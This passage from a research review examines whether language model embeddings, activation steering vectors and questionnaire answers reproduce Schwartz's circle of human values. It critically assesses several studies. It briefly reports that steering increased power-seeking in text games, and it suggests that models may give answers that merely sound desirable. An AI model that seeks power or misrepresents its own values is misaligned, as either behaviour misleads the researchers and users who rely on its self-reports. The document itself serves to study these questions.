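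Attitudes can also affect the explained part. People who like to think well of themselves may rate caring for others high and controlling others low. Within-person centring removes a general habit of giving high ratings, but not this selective one. Embeddings may reflect the same contrast, since one description is flattering and the other is not. Some of the agreement between embeddings and survey data about self-transcendence and self-enhancement could therefore come from a common view of what is admirable rather than from conflict between the motives.

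The weakness with opposites is the easiest of these to check. A researcher could split the 171 pairs of values by whether they correlate positively or negatively in the human data, then compute the agreement with the embeddings for each group. Both figures would be below 0.74, because each group covers a narrower range, but they should be similar if the embeddings represent conflict as well as compatibility. If the agreement were much weaker among the negative pairs, as the personality data suggest, the embeddings would be a good guide to which values are neighbours but a poor guide to which values conflict.

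## Do a language model's internal activations arrange values in the same circle?

Embeddings of questionnaire items show how values are related in short descriptions of people, but not what happens inside a chatbot's network when it advises someone or argues a point. Two studies from 2026 computed a direction in the network's activations for each of Schwartz's values and checked whether the directions form the value circle. The directions roughly formed the circle with some methods of computing them but not with others. Neither study compared the directions with people's survey answers, and the labels on the texts used to compute them may have produced part of the circle.

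### From embeddings to activations

An embedding model represents a whole sentence as one list of numbers, while a model that writes text produces many lists. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a few dozen layers. Every layer produces a new list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, each list contains 3,584 numbers. The model uses the activations to predict the next token, so training does not directly reward similar activations for similar sentences.

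Researchers who study activations therefore have to choose a layer and which tokens to use. Some average over every token of a reply, and others take only the last one. Activations also depend on what the model is writing. A questionnaire item always has the same embedding, but when a model replies to someone with a dull job, its activations will differ depending on whether it recommends quitting. Researchers can also change activations while the model is running and see how the text changes.

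### Computing a value vector

A value vector is the mean activation when a model expresses a value, minus the mean when it does not. Suppose a model has written four replies to people who want career advice, its activations contain only two numbers, and two labellers disagree about which replies express security:

| Reply | Activation | Expresses stimulation? | Security, labeller 1 | Security, labeller 2 |
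|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | (6, 3) | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | (4, 1) | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | (6, 1) | No | Yes | Yes |

The replies that express stimulation have a mean activation of (5, 3) and the others have a mean of (5, 1), so the value vector for stimulation is the difference, (0, 2). The vector for security depends on who labels the replies, even though the activations stay the same. The first labeller's judgments give (0, −2), which is opposite to stimulation, and the second labeller's give (2, 0), which is at right angles to it.

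This holds generally. If y is 1 for a reply that expresses the value and 0 for one that doesn't, and a is the activation, the value vector equals

v = Cov(a, y) / Var(y)

Two values' vectors will tend to be similar if their labels often occur on the same replies, and opposed if one label mostly excludes the other. Part of the geometry of value vectors therefore comes from the labelled texts.

It also matters whether researchers compare texts that express a value with neutral texts or with texts that express its reverse. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted models with descriptions of a value and of its reverse, written with GPT-4o, and looked for single neurons that were active at least three percentage points more often with one than with the other. This method can locate neurons that affect a value,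 but it can't test the circle, because its opposite for conservation is reversed conservation, not openness to change as in Schwartz's theory.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to its activations while it writes:

a* = a + αv

A larger α pushes the text more strongly towards the value, until its quality suffers.

### Twenty vectors and the theoretical circle

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tests the circle most directly. Its dataset has 26,428 examples, each with a question, a value, an answer that expresses the value and a neutral answer. Nearly all come from arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. Each argument's conclusion became the question, its premise became the answer that expresses the value, and a language model wrote the neutral answer. The twenty values are Schwartz's nineteen plus universalism–objectivity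 (the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view), which sits between universalism–tolerance and self-direction–thought on the circle.

For each value, they sampled 200 examples, kept a tenth for testing and computed a vector from the rest. They then subtracted the average of the twenty vectors from each one, as SQuID does with items instead of values. This removes anything the vectors have in common, including any general difference between human and machine prose. As with SQuID, it also forces some of the similarities between vectors to be negative.

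Abootorabi and colleagues used the theoretical circle as their benchmark. With twenty values at equal intervals, neighbours are 18° apart, and the predicted similarity of two values k steps apart is cos(k · 18°). This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. They compared the predicted and observed similarities of all 190 pairs by rank correlation, which uses only their order.

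They did this for seven steering methods. Four compute a direction from the activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three search for a change that makes the model more likely to give the value-expressing answer. The table gives the results for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which was trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

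| Method | How it finds the direction | Match with circle, base | Match with circle, instruction-tuned | Steering gain, base (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Difference in means among sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA | Difference in mean activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | The CAA direction, applied as a rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | Small steps towards value-expressing activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
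| BiPO | Optimised on preferences between answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | Optimised on the probability of answers | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | Imitates one training step towards the answers | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| None (raw activations) | Mean activation for value-expressing answers | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

The steering gain is the increase in how often the model picks the value-expressing answer over the neutral one. SAS, the best match, first uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each activation as a few active features from a large set.

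Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the difference-based methods sharpen a structure that is only partly visible in raw activations. But the comparison may be slightly unfair to the raw activations. In these, pairs of values from the same family were on average only 0.0009 more similar than pairs from opposing groups, compared with 0.395 for SAS. This small gap suggests that the researchers did not subtract the average from the raw activations, so the large component they all share dominated every similarity. Subtracting it might have raised the 0.22.

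### How good a match is 0.51?

The reported probability of a chance match, below one in ten trillion, is far too small because the calculation assumes that the 190 pairs of values are independent. A correlation of 0.51 would still very likely be higher than almost any random order of the values would produce. But vectors that put the four higher-order groups in the right places, with the values inside each group in random order, would score somewhat higher, at about 0.6. The result therefore supports a roughly circular arrangement but provides little evidence about the order of values within each group.

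A perfect score isn't a sensible target either, because the benchmark spaces the values evenly around the circle, while the theory allows uneven gaps. People's behaviour doesn't match the benchmark closely. *Value Faces* (2026) rated the values people showed in conversations and correlated the ratings for each pair of values. The correlations fell from 0.26 for adjacent values to −0.17 for opposite ones, and their rank correlation with distance around the circle was −0.54. *Steering Geometry* uses the same measure with the sign reversed, and its result for SAS is similar, at 0.51. The texts and ratings differ so much between the two papers that this similarity shows only that both results are in a plausible range.

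Several checks support the main finding. When Abootorabi and colleagues recomputed the vectors from 200 new examples per value, SAS scored 0.45 and CAA 0.44. When they had a model paraphrase the questions and both kinds of answer, the scores were 0.44 and 0.46, so the particular wording can't be creating the circle. Difference-based and optimised vectors also differed in a similar way when tested on Moral Foundations Theory, another account of what people care about, which sorts six moral concerns into two families. Difference-based vectors were more similar within a family than between families, while optimised vectors showed little or no such tendency.

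### Steering without a circle

On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, OPT steered the model about as well as SAS did, but its vectors barely matched the circle. A vector can therefore steer one value well without having the right relation to the vectors for other values. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that the optimised methods find shortcuts, because any direction that changes the model's answer meets their objective, even if the model doesn't use that direction to represent the value.

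Noise is another possible reason. If two runs of OPT for the same value produced unrelated vectors, no circle could appear among the twenty values' vectors, however the model represents those values. Repeating the optimisation from different starting points would show whether this happens.

Whether both kinds of method steer equally well also depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three optimised methods gained 6.0 to 7.5 points, while CAA, SphericalSteer and SAS gained 17.6 to 19.9. The methods that steered this model better mostly also produced a better circle. Only ODESteer combined a small gain (6.6 points) with a visible circle.

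### Do neighbours rise and opposites fall?

If a value vector captures how a value relates to others, steering towards stimulation should also make the model more likely to pick answers that express hedonism and less likely to pick those that express conformity. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by steering towards each value in turn and measuring the change in accuracy on the other nineteen, for 380 ordered pairs in total. Accuracy again means how often the model picks the value-expressing answer over the neutral one.

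Some steering vectors raise accuracy on almost everything, and some values are easy to raise with any vector. To remove both effects, the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each target value's average change. Suppose that steering towards stimulation raises hedonism by 12 points and conformity by 4, when the expected rise based on these averages is 8 points for each. The adjusted effects are +4 and −4, so conformity counts as suppressed even though the model picks conformity answers more often than before. The paper's statement that steering "suppresses" opposing values is true only in this relative sense.

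They then grouped the adjusted effects by distance around the circle, from one step to ten, and checked whether the ten averages fell steadily. A score of 1 means a perfectly steady fall. On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the difference-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 and the optimised ones between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99 and the optimised ones below zero. With only ten averages, chance could easily produce a score of 0.33 but not one of 0.99. Single entries are very noisy because each value has only about 20 test questions, so one changed answer moves accuracy by about five points.

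This is the best evidence that the circle in the vectors affects what a model does, because the test doesn't use the angles between vectors. Across seven methods and two models, transfer around the circle correlated at 0.84 with the vectors' match to the circle and at 0.78 with the steering gain, but fourteen cases are too few to tell which predicts transfer better.

### Model size and instruction tuning

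Within a family of models, larger ones matched the circle better. These are the results for CAA:

| Family | Match with circle, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.25 (0.8 billion parameters), 0.34 (2 billion), 0.41 (4 billion), 0.46 (9 billion) |
| Gemma-3 | 0.13 (1 billion), 0.30 (4 billion), 0.41 (12 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.24 (7 billion), 0.31 (14 billion), 0.33 (32 billion) |

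SphericalSteer produced the same trend in both Qwen families, while raw activations improved little and unevenly. Size matters less across families. Gemma-4-31B is much stronger in general use, but it scored 0.38, below a Qwen3.5 model with about an eighth of its parameters. Small differences between models call for some caution, because Abootorabi and colleagues report different scores for Llama-3.1-8B with the same method, 0.37 in their comparison of models and 0.50 in their comparison of methods.

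Instruction tuning had the opposite effect. On Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered the match from 0.51 to 0.33 for SAS, from 0.46 to 0.24 for CAA and from 0.22 to 0.13 for raw activations. The researchers call this "value geometry drift". Tuning could have made the values less distinct from each other, or it could have changed how the model represents them so that one direction at one layer captures them less well. Either change could lower the match with the circle, so the drop doesn't show which one happened.

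The finding also comes from a single pair of models, and tuning doesn't affect all model families the same way. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and tuned models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Tuning moved Llama, and Qwen slightly, towards allowing personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following cultural norms. Although this result concerns value priorities rather than structure, it is a reason to repeat the structural comparison on other families before treating the loss as a general effect of tuning.

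### Values with and without instructions

Instruction-tuned models retain some of the circle. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied several of these models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using Schwartz's older list of ten values. They had the model answer 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots, both with no instruction about values and with an instruction to prioritise a particular value, along with its definition. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each reply expressed the value.

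This produced two vectors per value, one for spontaneous expression and one for instructed expression, which pointed in partly similar directions. For each value, Han and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to separate the axis the two vectors share from a perpendicular axis along which they differ.

In a principal component analysis of the ten shared axes, two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variance. For ten unrelated directions of equal length, the figure would be about 22%, because subtracting their average leaves them spread evenly over nine dimensions. The shared axes therefore lie close to a plane, as a circle requires, but this doesn't show whether they follow the order of Schwartz's circle.

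To test the order, Han and colleagues fitted the map to the theoretical circle with Procrustes analysis. They report an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four higher-order groups and call this strong alignment. Four groups can be arranged around a circle in only three ways, so finding the correct order is weak evidence. If the test fits four group averages to the corners of a square, four random points would reach an R² of about 0.5. The statistically significant match for the ten separate values is better evidence, because ten values have 181,440 possible arrangements.

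The axes made by subtracting each value's spontaneous vector from its instructed vector did not recover the circle. This serves as a control, showing that the procedure doesn't produce a circle from every set of ten directions in the model. It also suggests that an instruction adds something unrelated to how values are organised. Much of what it adds is the same for all ten values, since the differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with each other.

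### Steering answers to the questionnaire

Han and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it answered Schwartz's questionnaires, including the PVQ-RR. The table lists how much the targeted value's score changed on the 1-to-6 scale, averaged over the ten values. They computed all the vectors from English text and tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

| Vector added | English | Average of five languages |
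|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | +1.86 | +1.74 |
| Instructed | +2.44 | +2.21 |
| Spontaneous, minus its overlap with instructed | +0.23 | +0.47 |
| Instructed, minus its overlap with spontaneous | +1.31 | +1.62 |

These effects are large, since an increase of two points turns "a little like me" into "like me". Removing the overlap eliminates most of the spontaneous vector's effect but less than half of the instructed vector's. The effect sizes are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer where steering raised questionnaire scores most. Steering worked less well on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With half the steering strength, its scores rose by 0.80 and 0.65 in English but fell by about 1.6 in Korean.

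A higher score for the targeted value doesn't show that the model's values are arranged in a circle, or even that the value became more important relative to the others. A vector that made the model call every portrait "very much like me" would also raise the score. Researchers could rule this out by subtracting the steered model's mean rating over all items, as in within-person centring. Because the questionnaire covers all ten values, they could also test the structure with Schwartz's own items by checking whether steering towards stimulation lowers the score for security.

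Other results suggest that a shift in ratings alone doesn't explain the whole effect. When the model answered the items in free text and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10, scores still rose by about one point on average. In a benchmark of text-based games, steering towards power increased power-seeking by 11.3% with the instructed vector and 6.6% with the spontaneous one, while steering towards benevolence reduced it by about 3%.

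### Causal graphs among values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, argue that the structure of values in language models differs significantly from the human one. Their evidence comes mainly from the models' answers to questionnaires, and they changed the models' activations only to obtain more varied answers.

Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT answered yes-or-no questions about seventeen values. Each model answered in 101 roles, such as a female energy manager with a given personality type, and with each of 25 changes to its activations. An algorithm then used the resulting 2,525 sets of scores to infer a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one value to another means that the first influences the second. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of values. It deletes a link if the two values are independent once others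 are held constant, then works out the direction of the remaining links where it can.

To test a graph, they changed one value and counted how often other values changed too. If the graph is good, the values its arrows lead to from the changed one should change more often than the rest. They compared each model's own graph with a reference graph that they describe as guided by Schwartz's theory.

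| Model and method of change | Own graph: predicted / other values | Reference graph: predicted / other values |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, by role | 0.69 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.60 |
| Gemma, by activations | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.53 |
| Llama, by role | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.50 |
| Llama, by activations | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.49 / 0.55 |

The reference graph failed, since the values it predicted would change did so less often than the others. But no human data went into the graph. GPT-4o drew it in response to a prompt that mentioned Schwartz's theory and common sense, and nobody has tested whether it predicts changes in people. Kang and colleagues also built each model's own graph from that model's answers, which gave it an advantage over the reference graph, even though they tested it with new roles and questions.

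The graph also represents Schwartz's theory poorly. The theory describes which values are compatible and doesn't claim that one value causes another. Few of the seventeen values come from the theory. Six are the types that Allport and Vernon's 1931 test measured, and others, such as social cynicism and anxiety disorder, are hardly values in Schwartz's sense. The study therefore shows that the causal links GPT-4o gave among these seventeen concepts do not describe two small models, but it can't show that the models differ from people.

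### The theory in the labels

Both studies that found a circle used texts labelled with Schwartz's values, and the labels could have introduced the circle. Han and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that it was an expert in Schwartz's theory, gave it the definition of one value, and asked how well a reply aligned with it. A labeller familiar with the theory might be more likely to find universalism in a reply full of benevolence, and less likely to find power. The same labeller judged both spontaneous and instructed replies, so any such tendency would end up in the part the two vectors share. That shared part formed the circle, so the lack of a circle in the vectors' differences does not rule out this explanation.

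Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini's labels on 91.5% of 300 items, so they are mostly reasonable. But accurate labels can produce a circle too. If people who write about helping friends often write about justice as well, correct labels for benevolence and universalism will occur together and their vectors will be similar. *Value Faces* found the circle in correlations between ratings of conversations, without using activations, which shows that labels alone can contain it.

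A model's knowledge of the theory is less likely to have influenced the results in *Steering Geometry*, because crowdworkers labelled most of its texts. But the same texts often appear under several values. The 9,324 source arguments yielded 25,517 examples, so each argument was used for nearly three values on average, and neighbouring values probably shared more arguments than distant ones. When Abootorabi and colleagues gave priority to arguments with a single value, which then made up about half the sample, the match on Qwen3.5-9B-Base fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAA fell only from 0.50 to 0.43. They attribute the decline at least partly to the changed mix of texts, since raw activations also matched less well. Having fewer shared arguments could explain the decline equally well, because it would also affect raw activations.

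A comparison from Yeste and Rosso's classifier experiments could help show whether a circle in the value vectors comes from the model or from the labelled texts. Besides the theoretical circle and a shuffled one, they tried distances based on how often two values label the same text. They calculated the similarity of two values as the number of texts with both labels divided by the number with at least one. If the value vectors followed these overlaps closely and matched the circle no better than the overlaps do, the circle would be a property of the labelled texts. A better match would mean that some of the circular structure came from the model.

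Comparing the vectors with people's answers would take even less work. Schwartz and Cieciuch have published the correlations among the nineteen values, and nineteen of the twenty vectors in *Steering Geometry* correspond to those values. Until someone makes that comparison, the 0.51 for activations can't be compared with the 0.74 that Pellert and colleagues found for item embeddings, because the 0.51 measures agreement with an idealised circle and the 0.74 measures agreement with survey data.

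## What happens when models answer the value questionnaire themselves?

Researchers can also have a chatbot rate the items of Schwartz's questionnaire. Unlike embeddings, these ratings indicate how important each value is as well as how the values relate to each other. In most studies, models rate benevolence or universalism high and power low, much as people do. Schwartz's circle of values appears reliably only when researchers tell the model to answer as someone who holds a particular value. Changing the instructions can also reorder the model's priorities.

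### One completed questionnaire or many

Researchers give a model the PVQ-RR by putting the instructions and the 57 items into a prompt and asking for a number from 1 to 6 for each item. They score the answers as they would a person's, so one completed questionnaire ranks all nineteen values.

The structure of the values is harder to measure, because correlations require sets of answers that differ. People's answers differ naturally, but a model given the same prompt twice may return the same 57 numbers. Some variation comes from the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable word, so its answers hardly vary. If a model produces only two different sets of scores, every correlation between values that change is exactly 1 or −1. Researchers therefore often have the model play many different people, called personas,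 and treat the personas as their sample.

In an early study of models' value priorities, *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-RR to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023. Each model completed it ten times, and the researchers compared the averages with Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from 49 cultural groups. All four models prioritized universalism and self-direction, and rated achievement, power and security lower than people do. Their profiles also differed enough for a statistical method to tell them apart.

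The prompt in this study told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each statement reflected that style. The answers are therefore a model's account of what its makers wanted. A model could draw an accurate account from public descriptions of itself even if it behaved quite differently.

### Six models and five prompts

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers also form the value circle. They gave the whole PVQ-RR in a single session to six models, all now old: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Each model completed it 300 times with each of five prompts, at temperature 0 and again at 0.7.

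- The basic prompt contained only the rating instructions.
- The names prompt added a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".
- The demographic prompt added a random age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- The persona prompt added a short biography that the model itself had written, for example of a 25-year-old marketing manager who loves her career.
- The Value Anchor prompt told the model to answer as a person who is, for instance, "obeying all rules and laws". The descriptions came from a different values questionnaire.

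For each set of 300 questionnaires, Rozen and colleagues correlated the value scores and drew an MDS map. They used Procrustes analysis to align it with the human map, then added up the squared distances between matching points. The result ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1, no match. The table gives the results at temperature 0.7.

| Model | Basic | Names | Demographic | Persona | Value Anchor |
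|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

With the basic prompt, the models' answers did not resemble those of a human population. The answers barely varied and were inconsistent across items that measure the same value. The Value Anchor prompt worked best on average, though GPT-4 did equally well with personas and Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic details.

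Rozen and colleagues also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the Value Anchor maps and the human map. These fit the table if the mismatch equals 1 − r², as is usual in Procrustes analysis. Converting the mismatches to correlations this way allows a rough comparison with the congruence coefficients for embeddings. GPT-4 with the basic prompt scores about 0.35, and Gemma 2 9B about 0.42, so neither map can be distinguished from a random arrangement of the values. The best Value Anchor maps score about 0.95, the same as the average human group and higher than the best embedding model, which scores 0.85.

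Temperature made a large difference with the other prompts. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased the mismatch from 0.42 to 0.82 for Gemma 2 9B with the basic prompt, and from 0.42 to 0.75 for Gemini with demographic details. The Value Anchor results changed by at most 0.02. Rozen and colleagues also tried giving the Llama models the items one at a time, which made no significant difference.

### Why anchoring produces a circle

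Rozen and colleagues had models answer as someone who holds one of Schwartz's values, then looked at how they rated the other eighteen. Ratings were high for the chosen value and its neighbours and fell steadily with distance around Schwartz's circle of values. In five of the six models, the scores roughly followed a sine wave.

That shape is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose value i is at angle θᵢ, and a persona anchored at angle a gives it the score cos(θᵢ − a). If the anchors are evenly spaced, each value's average over all personas is 0, and the correlation between values i and j is

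r = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

MDS will produce a perfect circle from these correlations, but the personas in this example differ only in their anchor. The circle also appears in data from real people, who differ in many other ways. With about twenty anchors and 300 runs, each anchor also accounts for roughly fifteen questionnaires. These will be nearly identical at temperature 0, so the effective sample size is closer to twenty than to 300.

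Rozen and colleagues conclude that language models have an implicit understanding of how human values are structured. The result supports this in a limited sense, since a model told that someone cares about obeying rules can predict how that person would probably rate social order and excitement. But similarity in wording might be enough for the task. A program could rate each item by the cosine similarity between the item's embedding and the anchor sentence's, after subtracting the average item. If this produced an equally good circle, the chatbots' answers would add little to what embeddings already show.

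The name, demographic and persona prompts are a harder test because the model has to infer what a given person values. Their mean mismatches of 0.34 to 0.42 correspond to correlations of roughly 0.76 to 0.81 with the human map, which is clearly better than chance but worse than the best embedding model.

### Which values models rate highest

Rozen and colleagues also ranked the values by their average scores and compared this ranking with the human one. Rank correlations exceeded 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, and were between 0.75 and 0.85 for the Value Anchor prompt. With that prompt at temperature 0, all six models ranked tradition and the two power values in the last three places, as people do.

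The models differed from people fairly consistently on the higher-ranked values. All six ranked universalism–tolerance among their top three values, while people rank it sixth. They ranked universalism–nature between fourth and tenth, compared with twelfth for people, and five of them ranked hedonism well below ninth, where people place it. Some prompts also produced more extreme scores than people's. When GPT-4 answered under different names at temperature 0, it gave six values the same average score, 0.66, and gave power–dominance −2.82, about twice as far below the average as people's −1.40.

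GPT-4 with the basic prompt was the main exception. It ranked conformity–rules first, where people rank it sixteenth, and benevolence–caring eighteenth, where people rank it first. But GPT-4 ranked universalism and self-direction highest when Hadar-Shoval and colleagues asked it about its creators' intentions. The two studies used different versions of the model, but the different instructions probably explain much of the contrast.

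Later studies cover many more models, with different questions.

| Study | Models | What the models answered | Rated high | Rated low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadar-Shoval and colleagues | 4 | PVQ-RR, on their creators' intentions | Universalism, self-direction | Achievement, power, security |
| Rozen and colleagues, Value Anchor | 6 | PVQ-RR, as people with a given value | Universalism–tolerance, benevolence | Tradition, power |
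| Segerer | 3 | An older, 40-item version of the questionnaire | Benevolence, universalism | Power and achievement, mainly in DeepSeek |
| Han, Choi and colleagues | 44 | Ratings of replies to real questions | Benevolence, security, self-direction | Power, achievement, tradition |
| Zhang and colleagues | 106 | Questions from the World Values Survey | Stimulation, in most closed models | Varies |

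*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) compared Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 to find out whether a Chinese model has different priorities. DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower, which Segerer links to collectivist culture. The estimated difference is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.28 to −0.10, and the models' explanations of their ratings suggest another reason for it, discussed below.

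### Items validated on people

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, wanted items closer to what chatbots do. They took 104 questions from chatbot conversations, an advice column and a Reddit forum, and had GPT-4o write five different replies to each. They recruited 681 people, who rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. An average of 46 people rated each reply. A reply counts as an item for a value if its ratings have a correlation of at least 0.3 with how strongly the raters hold that value.

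One question came from someone who spends money impulsively when bored. The reply suggested free adventures such as exploring the city, and agreement with it correlated at 0.35 with hedonism and −0.34 with security. This method uses people's own values instead of asking annotators which value a text seems to express. Han, Choi and colleagues found that annotators' labels often fail to predict who agrees with a text. They tested twenty items from each of two older datasets, and the label matched a correlation with people's own values for only one item from the first and two from the second.

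Some of the new items are probably spurious, though. The 520 replies and ten values yield 5,200 correlations, of which 549 passed the threshold, either positively or negatively. With 46 raters, about 220 of the 5,200 (4%) would pass by chance even if no reply were related to any value. Han, Choi and colleagues point out that when a reply correlates with two values in the same direction, the values are usually neighbours on the circle. This is weaker support than it seems, because neighbouring values correlate among the raters themselves, so a reply that matches one by chance will tend to match the other.

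The 44 models then rated the replies on the same scale. Most scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. Within the same family, larger models' scores varied more between values than those of smaller models, which were nearly the same for every value. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored higher on benevolence than its other models.

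Han, Choi and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer as different kinds of people, and compared the results with survey data from 37,498 Europeans. GPT-4o scored 0.58 points higher on tradition when answering as a man than as a woman, but in the survey women scored 0.11 points higher than men. Its left-wing and right-wing personas differed by 0.74 points on hedonism, compared with 0.03 in the survey. A simulated population can exaggerate or reverse real differences between groups. This is a problem for any study that derives structure from demographic personas, because correlations across personas depend on those differences.

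### A survey of 106 models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study so far, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, on 106 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked each model 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and repeated each question in 625 situations that varied economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten original values, using language models' votes on which values each question reflects.

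They conclude that models hold a narrow, idealised set of values that falls outside the range of human national groups. Stimulation came first in nine of the twelve closed models they describe in detail. Changing the situation affected power, stimulation and hedonism most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed.

The ranking is hard to accept as a measure of Schwartz's values, because the same scoring puts power second among people, after universalism, while the two power values come last in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data. The samples differ, but a gap this large suggests an error in the conversion from survey questions to Schwartz's values. If the conversion ranks power wrongly for people, it may also rank stimulation wrongly for models. The narrow range needs careful interpretation too. For a country, Zhang and colleagues measure how much people differ from each other, but for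 a model, they measure how much one system's answers vary across questions and situations. One would expect the variation within one model to be smaller, just as one person's answers vary less than a nation's.

### Wording and the order of options

Small changes in wording seem to matter little in these studies. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues reworded their prompt slightly and got very similar answers, and Rozen and colleagues found the same in initial tests. Changing what the model has to report matters more. For example, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) includes several versions of the instructions for the 40-item questionnaire. In one, the model answers like an individual reflecting on its internal state, and in another, it reports which values are typical of its responses and behaviour. A model could reasonably give different answers to the two.

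The layout of the answer options can also affect the result, although it has nothing to do with values. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reviews experiments on this, including one in which GPT-4 chose the option in a particular position up to 92% of the time. The researchers removed this bias only by averaging over all 32 arrangements of the prompt. In *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026), models chose between two replies shown in both orders. Position had a significant effect in all 18 model configurations with enough usable data. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second, so no single correction would suit every model.

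The standard remedy is to average over different prompts. Han, Choi and colleagues used three wordings, each with the options in normal and reversed order, and averaged the six ratings. Running one prompt many times is a poor substitute, as a simple model shows. Let each wording shift a score by an amount with variance W, and let each run add random noise with variance N. With p wordings and n runs of each, the error variance of the average is

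W/p + N/(pn)

Suppose W is 0.3 and N is 0.1. Running one wording a hundred times leaves an error variance of 0.301, while running ten wordings ten times each leaves 0.031. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which increasing repeats from one to twenty raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Averaging works only if the prompts ask the same thing in different ways. The mean of a model's answers about itself and its answers about its creators' intentions would describe neither. Averaging also requires a preference that remains once the bias is gone. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 43 models whose survey answers became nearly random after researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. The flat profiles of small models in *Value Portrait* may have a similar explanation.

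Changing the prompt may affect models' scores more than how they rank against each other. Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models on two cultural dimensions outside Schwartz's theory. The order of the models stayed much the same across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, even where scores shifted by more than a fifth of the scale. These rankings compare models on one dimension at a time, so they don't show that the order of values within one model is equally stable.

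### Letting models answer in their own words

Free-text replies don't depend on rating scales or answer options. Chetvergov and colleagues had models answer the 40-item questionnaire and write short replies to 5,144 situations. They used other language models to score which of the ten values each reply expressed. In the 14 configurations where they could compare a model's questionnaire profile with its free-text profile, the rank correlation was only 0.04.

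The questionnaire isn't necessarily to blame for all of this. The situations influence which values come up, since a dilemma about a dangerous AI system invites a reply about safety whatever the model's priorities. But the models also rated ready-made replies to the same situations, and those ratings correlated with the free-text profiles at a median of 0.43. Ratings of concrete replies thus agreed better with what the models wrote than their answers to the questionnaire did. (How far ratings predict choices is a question for the next section.)

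The value profile measured from a model's free-text replies also depends on the scorer, and a different scorer could put the values in a different order. One scoring method found no values in almost half of the replies, while another found several values in 96% of them. For single replies, the scorers' agreement with a reference method's value profiles ranged from 0.31 to 0.98. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on which values were present.

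### Desirable answers

Models may also give whichever answers sound best. Han, Choi and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and safe leads them to favour benevolence over power, but they didn't test this. Averaging over prompts can't correct such a tendency, because the tendency would push the answers to every prompt in the same direction. Subtracting a model's mean rating can't correct it either, because it would affect the ratings of some values more than others.

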